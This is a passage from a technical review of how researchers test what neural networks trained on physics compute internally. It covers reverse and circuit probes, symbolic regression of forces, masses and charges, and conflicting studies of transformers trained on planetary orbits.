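The reverse explanation is weaker. A linear probe given only AΔt would get an R² of zero for cos θ, because cos θ first falls and then rises as θ increases. A hidden state that encoded only AΔt would therefore be unlikely to produce the matrix exponential's score of 0.84.

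This control makes the matrix exponential the best of the three candidates. It cannot exclude a hidden state that contains the matrix exponential and something else, and Kantamneni and colleagues accept that the networks may combine it with other methods. Nor can it exclude a fourth method that nobody included. For example, a frictionless spring also obeys the exact rule

next x = 2 cos θ × (current x) − (previous x)

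This rule needs only cos θ, an entry of the matrix exponential, so a probe for the matrix exponential would get part of its score from a network that used this rule. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Transformers for Dynamical Systems* (2025) examines a related possibility, that attention works by combining a window of earlier measurements.

### The damped spring

The results were much weaker for springs that lose energy. The best probe scores were 0.51 for AΔt, 0.25 for (AΔt)³ and 0.54 for the matrix exponential. None of the three explained more than 16% of the variance of any hidden state, and together they explained less than a quarter.

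Kantamneni and colleagues suggest that these networks may use a method other than the three. They also note that damping adds more varying numbers to each matrix, and that a network can predict how a nearly motionless spring will move with little information about it. The probe scores did fall as the motion died away.

The short time steps probably also made the rivals harder to tell apart. Each step covered at most a thirteenth of an oscillation, to keep the motion from dying away too soon. Over a step that short, sin θ differs from θ by less than 4%, so for a lightly damped spring AΔt and the matrix exponential contain nearly the same numbers apart from a constant. This may be why their probe scores are so close, though it does not explain why all the scores are low.

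Networks trained only on damped springs that still oscillate could also predict the motion of springs too heavily damped to oscillate. The textbook solutions for the two cases have different forms, so Kantamneni and colleagues take this as a sign that the networks use a step-by-step method that covers both. The matrix exponential is such a method, but so is a version of the two-position rule with an extra factor for damping.

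### Testing the "if and only if" criteria

A hidden state usually has to store several quantities at once, which is a problem for the third criterion. Explaining most of the variance is neither necessary nor sufficient for a quantity to be used. Suppose a network solves y₂ = wx₂ with a hidden state whose two entries are w and x₂, and both vary equally. Then w explains only half of the variance, although every correct answer depends on it. Now suppose the entries are 10w and an unrelated quantity with the same spread as w, and the later layers use only the second entry. Then w explains 99% of the variance, but the network doesn't use it.

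Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, found a similar mismatch in trained networks. They trained a small network on 32-bit strings to report the value of one bit and whether the sum of four other bits was odd. These are outputs rather than intermediates, but the researchers measured explained variance as a reverse probe does. The network answered both questions perfectly on new strings. In the layer just before the output, the value of the single bit explained over 50% of the variance and the harder feature, whether the sum was odd, explained about 5%, according to *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025).

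Adding a vector for either feature could reverse the network's answer about that feature without changing its answer about the other, and the hard feature needed a smaller edit. Training the network on the hard feature first narrowed the gap in variance explained but did not close it. The share of variance a feature explains therefore depends partly on how difficult the feature is and when the network learned it.

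The fourth criterion also fails as a strict test. If an edit replaces the whole hidden state with a prediction from w, it deletes x₂ as well, and the network then gives a wrong answer even if it uses w. Some of the 16 failures in the y = wx networks may have happened in this way. A gentler edit would be

h → h + r(new w) − r(old w)

where r is the reverse probe's prediction. This changes the part of the hidden state that varies with w and leaves the rest. A successful edit can mislead too, since changing a correlated quantity may produce the right output. Edits based on AΔt beat guessing in 44% of the spring networks, even though Kantamneni and colleagues think that the networks probably do not use it.

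### Circuit probing

Another way to compare rival intermediates is to look for the weights that calculate each one. *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing* (Lepori, Serre and Pavlick, 2023) does this by learning a mask, a list of ones and zeros that switches off some of the neurons in one part of a layer. Training leaves the network's weights frozen and adjusts the mask so that the remaining neurons, called a circuit, give similar outputs for inputs with the same value of the candidate variable and different outputs for inputs with different values. A penalty on the number of weights kept favors smaller circuits.

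They test a circuit in two ways. In the first, they store its output for one example of each value, then classify each new input by finding the stored output most similar to the circuit's output for that input. In the second, they delete the circuit from the full network and measure the damage.

The first test of circuit probing used a one-layer transformer trained to compute a² − b² modulo 113. Because a² − b² equals (a + b)(a − b), the network could compute either the two squares or the sum and difference. Circuit probing scored 99% for each square and 1% for the sum and the difference. Interchange interventions gave almost the same figures. Deleting the circuit for a² reduced the network's accuracy from 100% to 0.8%. This drop is not very informative by itself, because the circuit contained 53% of the weights in that part of the layer.

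Linear probes agreed with circuit probing on this task, but another task showed that they could easily have been wrong. Lepori and colleagues trained a network to calculate a² + b, again using remainders, and looked for b², which this calculation does not need. Linear probes decoded b² with 100% accuracy. Each of the 113 values of b has its own input vector, and the hidden states have 128 numbers, so a linear probe has enough weights to learn the square that goes with each value. It could have decoded the squares in the first task in the same way, so its failure to decode the sum or the difference there is stronger evidence than its success with the squares.

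Circuit probing scored 54.9% for b², close to the score of about 50% expected from a circuit that identifies b but never calculates its square. Both b and −b have the same square, but only one of them is the stored example for that square, so such a circuit would match that value and miss its opposite. This makes 50% the right baseline, rather than the score from guessing.

Deleting the failed circuit for b² still ruined the network's performance. Erasing b² with the LEACE method of Belrose and colleagues also lowered accuracy throughout training, though notably less by the end. Erasing everything a linear probe can use to identify b² can also damage the record of b, which the network needs. Both tests would have wrongly suggested that the network uses b².

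The method can also track an intermediate through training. The circuit for a² developed gradually and exceeded 90% before the 10,000th pass through the training data, well before the network did well on new problems. Linear probes scored 100% almost from the start, when they can only have been detecting the identity of a.

Circuit probing requires a variable with discrete values, so a researcher would first have to sort the numbers in the spring matrices into bins. The researcher also still has to propose the candidates. Lepori and colleagues warn that in real-world models a failed search does not prove that the network lacks the variable. Circuit probing can delete a circuit but cannot set its variable to a new value, so it cannot test whether the output changes to the value that a formula predicts.

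### Making the rivals disagree

Sometimes a researcher can find inputs for which rival methods give different outputs. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-task Recurrence*, trained transformers on sequences where each number depends on earlier ones, again using remainders. If each number is the sum of the previous three, it also equals twice the previous number minus the number four places back. After 1, 1, 1, 3, both formulas give 5. Changing the first number to 9 leaves the sum at 5, but the second formula then gives 6 − 9 = −3.

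Chen and colleagues also tested networks on simpler sequences, where each number depends on the previous two. They replaced the early numbers with random ones and kept a short valid ending. The networks continued the ending correctly at least 98% of the time, so they did not need the earlier numbers. When some numbers had been hidden during training, half of the networks tested on a related task no longer consistently followed the simple rule. Networks trained with gaps can use several equivalent formulas, depending on which numbers are visible, so there may be no single intermediate to find.

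The same approach could test the two-position rule for springs. Raising only the second-to-last position by 0.1 would lower that rule's prediction by 0.1 if its estimate of cos θ stayed the same. If the network used the matrix exponential instead, its prediction would change only to the extent that the altered position changed its estimate of the matrix.

*Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (Dai, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compared rival intermediates inside the language model Qwen3-1.7B. The model had to predict the next symbol from sources with unobserved conditions, like the two coins, and had no special training for this task. One candidate was the exact belief about the current condition, and another was a bigram prediction, which uses only the latest symbol. Probes could read both from the hidden states.

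In one source, the conditions changed slowly and the symbols were noisy, so good predictions required a long memory. Editing the belief changed the output as expected, while editing the bigram prediction had almost no effect. In the other source, the latest symbol nearly revealed the condition, making the belief and the bigram prediction almost the same. Editing either one changed the output as expected, so this result does not show which one the network uses.

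A third candidate, a weighted combination of the last four symbols, had a stronger effect than the bigram prediction when a long memory was needed. Dai and colleagues conclude that the model approximates the belief from a limited window of recent symbols. But their main comparison kept only the eight directions in which the hidden states vary most. A quantity the model uses but that explains little variance, like the hard feature in Lampinen and colleagues' experiment, could lie outside those directions.

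## Recovering constants and formulas with symbolic regression

Kantamneni and colleagues had to think of the matrix exponential before they could look for it in their spring networks. Symbolic regression searches for a short formula that fits given data, so it generates the candidates itself. *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (Wetzel, Ha and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes verifying a concept researchers already have in mind from discovering a new one. Discovery needs stricter checks, because a search through millions of formulas will almost always find one that fits.

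### How a search builds formulas

Search programs store a formula as a tree. The tree for y₁/x₁ has a division sign at the top and branches leading to y₁ and x₁. Many programs begin with a population of random trees, keep those that fit the data best, and make new trees from them. Mutation changes part of a tree, for example by turning the division into a multiplication. Crossover moves a branch from one tree to another, so y₁/x₁ and 5(x₂ + 3) might produce y₁/(x₂ + 3).

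A long enough formula can fit anything, including noise, so the search also has to penalise length. Ibata, Tenachi and colleagues (2026), in *NestyNet. III. Symbolic Regression from Analytic Neural Surrogates*, write the goal as minimising

Σ (y − f(x))² + λC(f)

where f is the formula, C(f) is its complexity, such as the number of operations, and λ sets the price of complexity.

Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, the founding study of this approach to neural networks, used a different rule. They list the most accurate formula of each length and choose the one where the error falls most steeply:

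score = (ln E′ − ln E) / (C − C′)

Here E and C are the error and length of a formula, and E′ and C′ are those of the next shorter formula on the list. The table shows part of one list, with scores computed from the errors. The search was for a formula describing how one particle pulls another with a force proportional to 1/r, where r is the distance between them. In the formulas, Δx and Δy are the two components of the displacement, and m₂ is the mass of the particle that pulls.

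| Formula | Length | Average error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| −34.8Δx/r² | 8 | 31.2 | 0.39 |
| −15.6m₂Δx/r² | 10 | 7.93 | 0.68 |
| (Δy − 15.6m₂Δx)/r² | 12 | 6.96 | 0.07 |
| (10.7Δy − 15.5m₂Δx)/r² | 14 | 2.48 | 0.52 |
| (4.59m₂Δy − 15.5m₂Δx)/r² | 16 | 0.47 | 0.84 |
| (4.55m₂Δy − 15.5m₂Δx)/r² − 0.238 | 18 | 0.42 | 0.05 |

The best formula has length 16, and it has the right form. A pull of strength m₂/r acts along the direction (Δx, Δy)/r, so its components have r² in the denominator.

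The rule's answer is not always this clear. In the list for an inverse-square force, −142m₂Δy/r³ scores 0.44 although it omits the smaller Δx term. A formula that includes this term but also has a constant that should not be there scores 0.42.

### Why researchers search parts of a network

The number of possible formulas grows extremely fast with length. Ibata and colleagues calculate that the longest formula in AI Feynman, a standard test set of physics equations, has 40 symbols, and that there are about 1.4 × 10³² ways to fill in its expression tree even if the tree's shape is already known.

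Symbolic regression takes far fewer trials when the parts of a formula can be searched for separately. Suppose the formula applies an outer function to a sum of an inner function's outputs, and finding each function takes a billion trials. Searching for both together takes a billion times a billion trials, while searching for them separately takes two billion. Separate searches are impossible from the raw data alone, because the data don't contain the inner function's outputs. A trained neural network with the same two-part structure provides inputs and outputs for each part.

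Cranmer and colleagues also applied a search program directly to the raw data for six particles that attract each other with an inverse-square force. It returned a meaningless formula that fitted poorly.

### Forces between simulated particles

Cranmer and colleagues used graph networks, which process objects and the links between them. For each pair of particles, one part of the network turns their properties, such as position, mass and charge, into a vector called a message. The network adds up the messages that reach each particle, and a second part predicts the particle's acceleration from the sum. The training labels are accelerations. Multiplying a label by the particle's mass gives the total force on that particle, but neither the inputs nor the labels include the force from each neighbour.

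An ordinary message had 100 numbers. In some networks, the researchers limited it to two or three, one for each dimension of the simulation. In others, they kept all 100 but penalised either the size of the numbers or the information they carried, which pushed most of them towards carrying no information.

There is a mathematical reason to expect forces in a small message. Suppose the network predicts accelerations perfectly for any number of neighbours, and let g be the part that turns messages into a force. Forces add, so for messages e₁ and e₂,

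g(e₁ + e₂) = g(e₁) + g(e₂)

This makes g linear. If the message also has as many numbers as the force, g is reversible, and each message must be a linear transformation of the true force. Each number in a message may therefore mix the horizontal and vertical parts of the force, as 4.59Δy − 15.5Δx does.

To check this, Cranmer and colleagues took the two or three message numbers that varied most and predicted them from the true forces. The R² was between 0.947 and 1.000 with the size limit, but never exceeded 0.036 with no limit or penalty. They then ran symbolic regression on the message number that varied most. The table shows how often this recovered the right law, with one network for two dimensions and one for three.

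| Force | No limit | Size limit | Penalty on size | Penalty on information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electric charges | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| 1/r attraction | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| 1/r² attraction | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Springs | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Total | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 4 of 8 |

The unrestricted networks often predicted accelerations about as well as the others. For springs in two dimensions, their test error was 0.047, compared with 0.046 for the networks with the size limit. Their R² was low, but like a reverse probe, it measures only how well the forces predict a few of the 100 message numbers. A probe that reads all 100 might still recover the forces.

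The formula selected for the 1/r force contains the mass of the particle that pulls but not the mass of the particle being pulled. The network can leave out the second mass because it cancels when the force is divided by it to give the acceleration. The message is therefore strictly an acceleration rather than a force.

### A formula for dark matter

Cranmer and colleagues knew the right answer for the particle simulations, but they also tried a problem with no known formula. They used a simulation of the universe with 215,854 halos, which are clumps of dark matter. The network had to predict how much denser than average the matter around each halo is, from the positions, velocities and masses of the halos. With the penalty on size, only one of the 100 message numbers varied noticeably.

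Symbolic regression on the two parts of the network gave

δ = C₁ + e/(C₂ + C₃M)

e = Σ (C₄ + Mⱼ) / (C₅ + (C₆dⱼ)^C₇)

where δ is the excess density, M is the halo's own mass, and Mⱼ and dⱼ are the mass and distance of each neighbour. The C's are constants that the researchers fitted to the data again afterwards. The average error was 0.088, compared with 0.121 for a formula designed by hand.

The hand-designed formula adds up the mass of all neighbours within a fixed distance. The new formula looks different but behaves similarly, because the fitted exponent C₇ is about 20. With such a high power, a neighbour's contribution falls from 89% of its maximum at 10% below a certain radius to 13% at 10% above it. The intermediate quantity e is therefore roughly the total mass within that radius, with a slightly gradual cutoff.

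To test the formula outside the range of the data used to fit it, they repeated the whole procedure without the 20% of halos that had δ above 1, and found the same formula. On the omitted halos, the network's error rose from 0.063 to 0.142, while the formula's rose only from 0.081 to 0.089.

This makes the formula more useful to cosmologists, but weaker as a description of the network. On the training halos, the network was more accurate than the formula, so it must have used something the formula leaves out. On the omitted halos, the two behaved quite differently. To show that a network computes a formula, researchers need to replace the relevant part of the network with the formula, without refitting its constants to the data, and check that the modified network reproduces the original's outputs, including its mistakes.

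### Masses in the Solar System

In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022) trained a graph network on 30 years of positions of 31 bodies (the Sun, the planets and the larger moons) to predict each body's acceleration. Unlike the particle networks, this network did not receive the masses as inputs. Each body had one adjustable number, v, which is a constant rather than part of a hidden state. Training adjusted these numbers along with the weights.

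The architecture included two of Newton's laws. The network divided the total force on a body by its v, as in Newton's second law (force equals mass times acceleration). It also computed only one force for each pair of bodies and applied it in opposite directions to the two, as the third law requires.

These assumptions are what make v a mass. Body j, with true mass mⱼ, gives body i an acceleration of Gmⱼ/r², where G is the gravitational constant. To predict this, the network needs a force of vᵢGmⱼ/r² on body i. By the same reasoning, it needs a force of vⱼGmᵢ/r² on body j. The third law makes the two equal, so

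vᵢ/mᵢ = vⱼ/mⱼ

and every v must be the same multiple of the true mass. Without the third law, v could be an arbitrary label for each body, from which the network could look up how strongly that body pulls.

The multiple remains unknown because doubling every v and every force leaves all the accelerations unchanged. Lemos and colleagues therefore fixed the Sun's v at 1 and recovered the other masses relative to the Sun's. The average error was about 9.1% across all bodies and ten training runs from different random starting points.

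Results for individual bodies varied widely around this average. A body's mass cancels out of the equation for its own acceleration, so it can be inferred only from the body's pull on others. Mercury and Venus have no moons, and small moons such as Phoebe and Nereid barely affect other bodies, so their masses were recovered inaccurately. The correlation between a body's gravitational influence and the error in its mass was −0.64 on logarithmic scales.

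The researchers then ran symbolic regression on 500 examples of the force between two bodies. Newton's law of gravitation scored best among more than 100 million formulas tested. They replaced the network's force function with this formula and refitted the masses, which reduced the average error to 1.6%. The formula also predicted the orbits over the next three years more accurately than the original network did.

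### Atomic charges from energies and forces

Chemists face a similar problem with electric charge. They train networks on quantum-mechanical calculations to predict the energy of a group of atoms and the force on each atom. Most of these networks use only information about each atom's close neighbours, so they miss electric forces that act over longer distances.

In *Machine learning of charges and long-range interactions from energies and forces*, King, Kim and colleagues (2025) added a part to their model that gives each atom a number q based on its surroundings. A fixed formula then computes the long-range electric energy, treating these numbers as charges. The training labels contain only energies and forces. Each term of the formula multiplies two q's, so reversing the sign of every q leaves the energy unchanged, and the researchers have to set the overall sign using known chemistry.

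The first tests of the method used simulations where the true charges are known. In a gas of 128 atoms with charges of +1 or −1, the learned charges were nearly exact after 10 training examples. In salt water, where oxygen, hydrogen, potassium and fluorine each have a different charge, reaching that accuracy took a few hundred examples.

In real molecules, electrons spread out between atoms, and chemists use several rules for dividing them up, so there is no single true charge to compare the learned charges with. *Simultaneous learning of static and dynamic charges* notes that none of these rules is clearly best. For a set of small protein fragments, the squared correlation between the learned charges and those from one standard definition was 0.87, and the standard definitions disagreed with each other by similar amounts.

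King and colleagues therefore also checked quantities that do not depend on how the electrons are divided. One is the dipole moment, which measures how far positive and negative charge are separated in a molecule. Its squared correlation with the reference values was 0.991. A squared correlation ignores errors of scale, but the average error was also small, at 0.089 units compared with 0.063 for dipoles calculated from the standard charges. Another is the Born effective charge, which measures how the dipole changes when an atom moves. The squared correlation was 0.976 for dipole changes in the direction of the atom's movement and 0.838 for changes in other directions. *Long-range electrostatics for machine learning interatomic potentials is easier than we thought* (2025) later found that predictions of Born effective charges became accurate with fewer training examples than predictions of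 forces.

The learned numbers may capture only part of the charge, however. For a pair of gold atoms on magnesium oxide, the learned charges were much smaller than the standard ones and mostly confined to the gold and to impurities in the oxide. King and colleagues suggest that the short-range part of the network accounted for the rest. When they added the impurities, the changes in the learned charges still matched the changes in the standard ones. What q represents therefore depends partly on what the rest of the network can model without it.

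Ibrahim (2026), in *Exact periodic electrostatics for latent-charge machine-learning potentials*, reports that energies and forces in small training examples only weakly constrain the scale of the charges and how charge is split between neighbouring atoms. In tests on clusters of table salt with a total charge of +1, the learned charges missed this total by about 0.8 in one type of cluster and 1.8 in another. Yet the average energy error was only 0.58 meV per atom, compared with 0.42 for a network forced to have the right total and 1.44 for one without charges.

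Even the network with the right total charge gave some chlorine atoms a positive charge, although chlorine in salt is negative. Accurate energies and forces are therefore weak evidence for correct charges. King and colleagues had reported that total charges usually come out nearly right without being constrained. Ibrahim built the network differently from King's, so King's may not give chlorine the wrong sign.

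### When a neuron stores an unknown function of the quantity

A neuron in a network for the y = wx task might store w², log w or some stranger function of w. An ordinary search would have to find the formula for w and the unknown function together. Patel and Wetzel (2024), in *Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Latent Spaces with Symbolic Gradients*, avoid this by comparing gradients. A gradient lists how fast a quantity changes as each input changes. If a neuron stores φ(w), where φ is the unknown function, the chain rule of calculus gives

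gradient of φ(w) = φ′(w) × gradient of w

The unknown function changes the length of the gradient, and perhaps its sign, but otherwise leaves its direction alone.

If x₁ = 2 and y₁ = 6, then w = y₁/x₁ = 3. The gradient of w with respect to x₁ and y₁ is (−1.5, 0.5), and the gradient of w² is (−9, 3). Dividing either gradient by its length gives (−0.95, 0.32). The method calculates these normalised gradients for the neuron on many inputs, then searches for a formula whose gradients point the same way. The researcher can then plot the neuron against the formula to see what φ looks like.

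This could also help rule out correlated observables. A neuron that only copies y₁ has the gradient (0, 1), which clearly differs from (−0.95, 0.32) even if x₁ varies so little that y₁ predicts w almost perfectly. But if x₁ hardly varied during training, the network may not have learned the right response to it, which would make its gradient in that direction unreliable.

The method cannot distinguish y₁/x₁ from its square or its logarithm, because their normalised gradients match. It also cannot identify a function of a single input, whose normalised gradient is always 1 or −1. If a neuron combines two quantities, the method will search for a formula for the combination.

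*Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Classifiers with Symbolic Gradients* (2024) applied the same idea to networks that classify inputs. Symbolic regression on the class labels found three of six formulas for the boundary between classes, while matching gradients found suitable formulas for all six. Away from the boundary, the network's gradients still contain information about its shape, but the labels contain little.

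Ibata and colleagues use gradients to find a helpful internal coordinate, meaning a combination of inputs on which the rest of the formula depends. They first fit a neural network to the data, using a design that gives very accurate derivatives. One of their test problems is the energy formula

y = μ√(Bx² + By² + Bz²)

The network's derivatives show that y is a function of μ multiplied by a function of the three B's. The gradient with respect to the B's always points along (Bx, By, Bz), which suggests that the second function depends only on Bx² + By² + Bz². That leaves two functions of one variable, which are easy to identify.

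For harder problems, their program proposes coordinates and scores each one by how well simple functions of it fit the data. It fits the constants before scoring the coordinate, whereas an ordinary search can discard a formula that has the right coordinate because its constants are wrong. The program recovered all 120 AI Feynman equations from data without noise, which no earlier program had done. But the network in this method only stands in for the data, so a coordinate found this way need not be one that another network uses.

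### How a good fit can mislead

Different formulas can give almost the same values over a narrow range. The formula e^(−2(r − 1)) stays within about 1.1% of 1/r² between r = 0.9 and r = 1.1, but at r = 3 it is a sixth as large. Earth's distance from the Sun stays within 2% of its average, so accelerations at those distances alone would barely distinguish the two formulas. Lemos and colleagues had data on bodies at many distances. Symbolic regression has also produced implausible laws of gravity from transformers fine-tuned on orbits.

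Testing a formula on inputs outside the training range, called an out-of-distribution test, can expose such formulas, as it could have done with the omitted halos. King and colleagues ran such a test on the boundary between two solids. Adding charges reduced the typical force error from 78.8 to 67.8 meV/Å on structures like those in training, and from 116.3 to 40.5 meV/Å on a much larger structure. The three extra years of orbits are a weaker test of Newton's law, because the planets and moons stay at about the same distances from each other.

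Sometimes even perfect data allow several laws. Morina, Scholl and Holler (2026), in *Symbolic Recovery of PDEs from Measurement Data*, give the example

u = e^(x − t)

where x is position and t is time. The rate of change of u over time equals −u, as if u were decaying. It also equals minus the slope of u with respect to x, as if a fixed shape were moving to the right. Any mixture of the two with weights that add up to one works as well. Their program chose 98% decay and 2% movement. A penalty on the total size of the coefficients would be the same for pure decay, pure movement and an equal mixture, so it gives no reason to prefer one of them.

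Morina and colleagues prove that this cannot happen under certain conditions. If the program can express the true law, then as the measurements become complete and free of noise, its results approach laws that fit the data with the smallest penalty. If only one law fits, the results approach that law. For laws that are weighted sums, having only one fit requires that no term is a weighted sum of the others. In the example, u and its slope are equal, so this condition fails.

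The theorem applies only if the program can express the true law, which depends on the operators the researchers allow. In a simulated chemical reaction that included the term u²v, a program limited to products of two variables had large errors, while one that allowed products of three did much better. Adding sines and division made the results worse again, because the larger search needed nearly complete measurements and succeeded from fewer starting points. Lemos and colleagues allowed only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, and supplied the distance r as an input, which suits an inverse-square law well.

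Units can restrict the possible formulas even more. If a program must build an acceleration by multiplying powers of G, one mass M and one distance r, the only combination with the right units is GM/r². The program could return this formula without any data, so its result would not be evidence for the formula.

The choice of architecture can also determine part of the answer. Cranmer and colleagues trained a second kind of network on the same particle simulations, one that adds up energies instead of forces. For electric charges, symbolic regression then recovered the formula for potential energy. The force and energy descriptions are both correct, but the researchers' design determined which one they found. Similarly, a network designed with a position for mass or charge will always have a number there. The evidence that this number represents mass or charge is that its values match independent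 measurements, or that predictions get worse when the researchers change them.

Repeating the search helps identify results that depend on luck. For springs in three dimensions with the penalty on information, Cranmer and colleagues report that one program's search failed, while another program succeeded in their main comparison. Lemos and colleagues used the spread across their ten runs as a rough guide to the uncertainty in each mass, but warn that it is not a true estimate of the error. All ten runs share the same data and assumptions, so they can all give similar wrong values.

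Agreement across different samples is a stronger check. Ibata and colleagues gave their program separate estimates of the gravity from each kind of visible matter in a set of galaxies. The program combined them into one quantity, the total acceleration due to visible matter, and the resulting relation also held for galaxies left out of the search. Several formulas linking this quantity to the observed acceleration fitted about equally well, so the data supported the intermediate quantity more strongly than any one formula that used it.

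## Gravity in transformers trained on orbits: three studies that disagree

Lemos and colleagues recovered Newton's law of gravitation from a graph network, but they had built two of Newton's laws of motion into its design. Three later studies tested whether transformers, which have no physics built in, compute gravitational force. They reached different conclusions, largely because they used different tests.

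### Fine-tuning an orbit predictor to output forces

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets. The network received the positions of the bodies at weekly or six-monthly intervals and had to predict the next position. Each coordinate was sorted into one of 7,000 bins. On new systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999. A high R² is easy to reach because planets move little in a week, but the network's squared error was also about 6,000 times smaller than the error from predicting that each body stays at its last position.

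Neither the inputs nor the labels contained forces. To test whether the network had learned about them anyway, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned it, continuing to train all its weights on the new task of predicting forces. They began with the planets of our solar system and supplied the true force at 1% of the positions. The network predicted the forces at the other positions poorly.

They then fine-tuned the network to output the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems, and ran symbolic regression on its outputs. The true law is F ∝ m₁m₂/r². The search returned a different formula for each of five samples, including

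F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)) and F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁)

As a control, they ran the same search on the outputs of a simple nearest-neighbour model given the true masses, positions and velocities. The search found Newton's law in all five samples.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it had a different law for each sample. But they drew all five samples at random from the outputs of one fine-tuned network, which computes a single function. The five formulas more likely differ because no short formula fits that function. If m₁ is the planet's mass, which is at most a thousandth of the Sun's, the first formula above gives 0.540 for every planet.

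### The inductive bias probe

Vafa and colleagues also designed a more general test, the inductive bias probe. An inductive bias is a tendency to generalise in one way rather than another when the data allow both. The probe fine-tunes copies of a network on many small datasets whose labels depend only on the state of the system, such as the board in Othello. It then compares the copies' predictions on new inputs. Unlike an ordinary probe, it changes the network's weights.

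For Othello, each dataset had 100 examples and gave every board a random label of 0 or 1. Nobody can work out the label of an unseen board, so the test does not score predictions as right or wrong. It uses two measures:

respecting state = P(same prediction, given the same board)

distinguishing state = 1 − P(same prediction, given different boards)

The test measures how well a network respects state and how well it distinguishes states. Both scores are rescaled so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. The test needs both because a network that outputs 1 for every input respects state perfectly but does not distinguish states at all.

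Training on Othello clearly taught a transformer something about the board that scores for respecting and distinguishing state did not capture. The trained network scored 0.70 for respecting state and 0.62 for distinguishing it, both worse than the 0.71 and 0.84 of a transformer that started from random weights. But when Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned both networks to report which colour had more discs, the Othello-trained network was right 95.6% of the time and the other 75.4%.

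For orbits, the labels were linear functions of the masses, positions and velocities. In the test, the network's predictions for two inputs did not vary together as much as those of a simple model that received the true state. The network often made similar predictions for very different states, and its predictions often differed when the states were similar.

### Othello boards with the same legal moves

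In Othello, the networks tended to group boards that allow the same next moves. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a network to output the whole board, it often got some squares wrong, but the legal moves on the predicted board frequently matched those on the real one. In the inductive bias probe, the transformer's score for distinguishing boards was 0.46 when the boards had the same legal moves and 0.63 when their legal moves differed. Four other network designs showed the same pattern.

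Although this seems to conflict with the linear probes that read the Othello board almost perfectly and the edits that changed single discs, Beckmann and colleagues found both patterns together in the taxi network. They sorted Manhattan's intersections into 104 groups with the same legal moves. For 91% of intersections, the direction that encodes the intersection was more similar to its own group's average than to any other group's, yet nearly every intersection could still be identified from the hidden states. A network can distinguish all the states while placing those with the same legal moves close together. After fine-tuning on 100 examples, it will tend to treat states that it places close together alike. The grouping is evidence about how the network generalises from a few labels, and does not show that it fails to represent the rest of the board.

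### Two explanations for the missing force

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the way the orbit network receives coordinates. Each coordinate bin has its own input vector, which starts random, so before training the vectors for neighbouring bins are no more alike than those for distant ones. In the trained network, a linear probe on the input vectors recovered each coordinate with an R² of only 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. Liu and colleagues argue that a network that represents positions this poorly cannot calculate distances, let alone forces.

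Liu and colleagues trained their own transformers on continuous coordinates instead, adding noise to the inputs during training to keep errors from building up in long forecasts. They also varied the context, the number of past positions the network can use. With a context of two positions, a linear probe recovered the force with an R² of about 0.999. With 100 positions, this fell to about 0.9, while the R² for the size, shape and orientation of the orbit's ellipse rose from about 0.9 to 0.998. They call the first network Newtonian and the second Keplerian, after Johannes Kepler, who described orbits as ellipses. The networks with longer contexts made more accurate forecasts.

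Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, blame the fine-tuning, which they argue overwrites the hidden states that researchers want to examine. They repeated the orbit experiment with a linear probe on the frozen network and compared the probe with other methods on 50 sets of systems unlike those used in training.

| Method | Correlation with the true force | Average error |
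|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the frozen network | 0.91 | 24.5% |
| Neural probe on the frozen network | 0.88 | 22.5% |
| Linear probe on the raw input | 0.45 | 65.2% |
| Fine-tuning the last layer | 0.65 | 45.3% |
| Fine-tuning all layers | 0.05 | 81.5% |

After full fine-tuning, the hidden states in the deeper layers were very different from the originals. Among the units that changed most, the strongest correlations with the planet's speed and distance fell by about 0.15, while the strongest correlations with mass did not change.

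The three studies differ in much more than whether they froze the network.

| | Vafa and colleagues | Liu and colleagues | Internò and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Many star and planet masses; coordinates in 7,000 bins | One planet per orbit and the same pull from every star; continuous coordinates | A repeat of the Vafa experiment |
| Target | Force vectors scaled within each orbit; unscaled force strengths | Force per unit of planet mass | Force vectors |
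| Test | Fine-tuning all layers | Linear probe on the best layer | Linear probe on one frozen layer |
| Controls | Nearest-neighbour model with the true state | Other context lengths | Raw input, neural probe, two kinds of fine-tuning |
| No score reported for force | Fine-tuned random network | Raw input, random network | Random network |

### Whether positions determine the force

A light planet's orbit, like those of the small moons in the Solar System study, reveals almost nothing about the planet's own mass. But the force on the planet is proportional to that mass, and planet masses in Vafa and colleagues' simulations ranged from a ten-millionth to a thousandth of the Sun's. Across systems drawn from the simulations' parameter ranges, planet mass accounts for about two thirds of the variance in the logarithm of the force, and no network could infer that part from the positions.

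Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this by including two labelled moments from every test system in the fine-tuning data. But the network could use them only by memorising a separate constant for each of 1,000 systems. The nearest-neighbour model received the masses directly, so its success does not show that the task could be done from positions alone.

They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with more similar masses. For such pairs, the two distances from the common centre of mass give the ratio of the masses, and the size and period of the orbit give their sum. The network still did badly, and symbolic regression returned F ∝ m₁e^(−r). This result is harder to dismiss, but these bodies had at most a hundredth of the Sun's mass and so moved slowly. A typical pair 21 AU apart (1 AU is the Earth–Sun distance), with a combined mass of 0.01 Suns, takes about 960 years to complete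 one revolution. A sequence covers about 250 years when sampled every six months and only 10 years when sampled weekly. In ten years, gravity bends the path by about 0.04 AU, or three bins.

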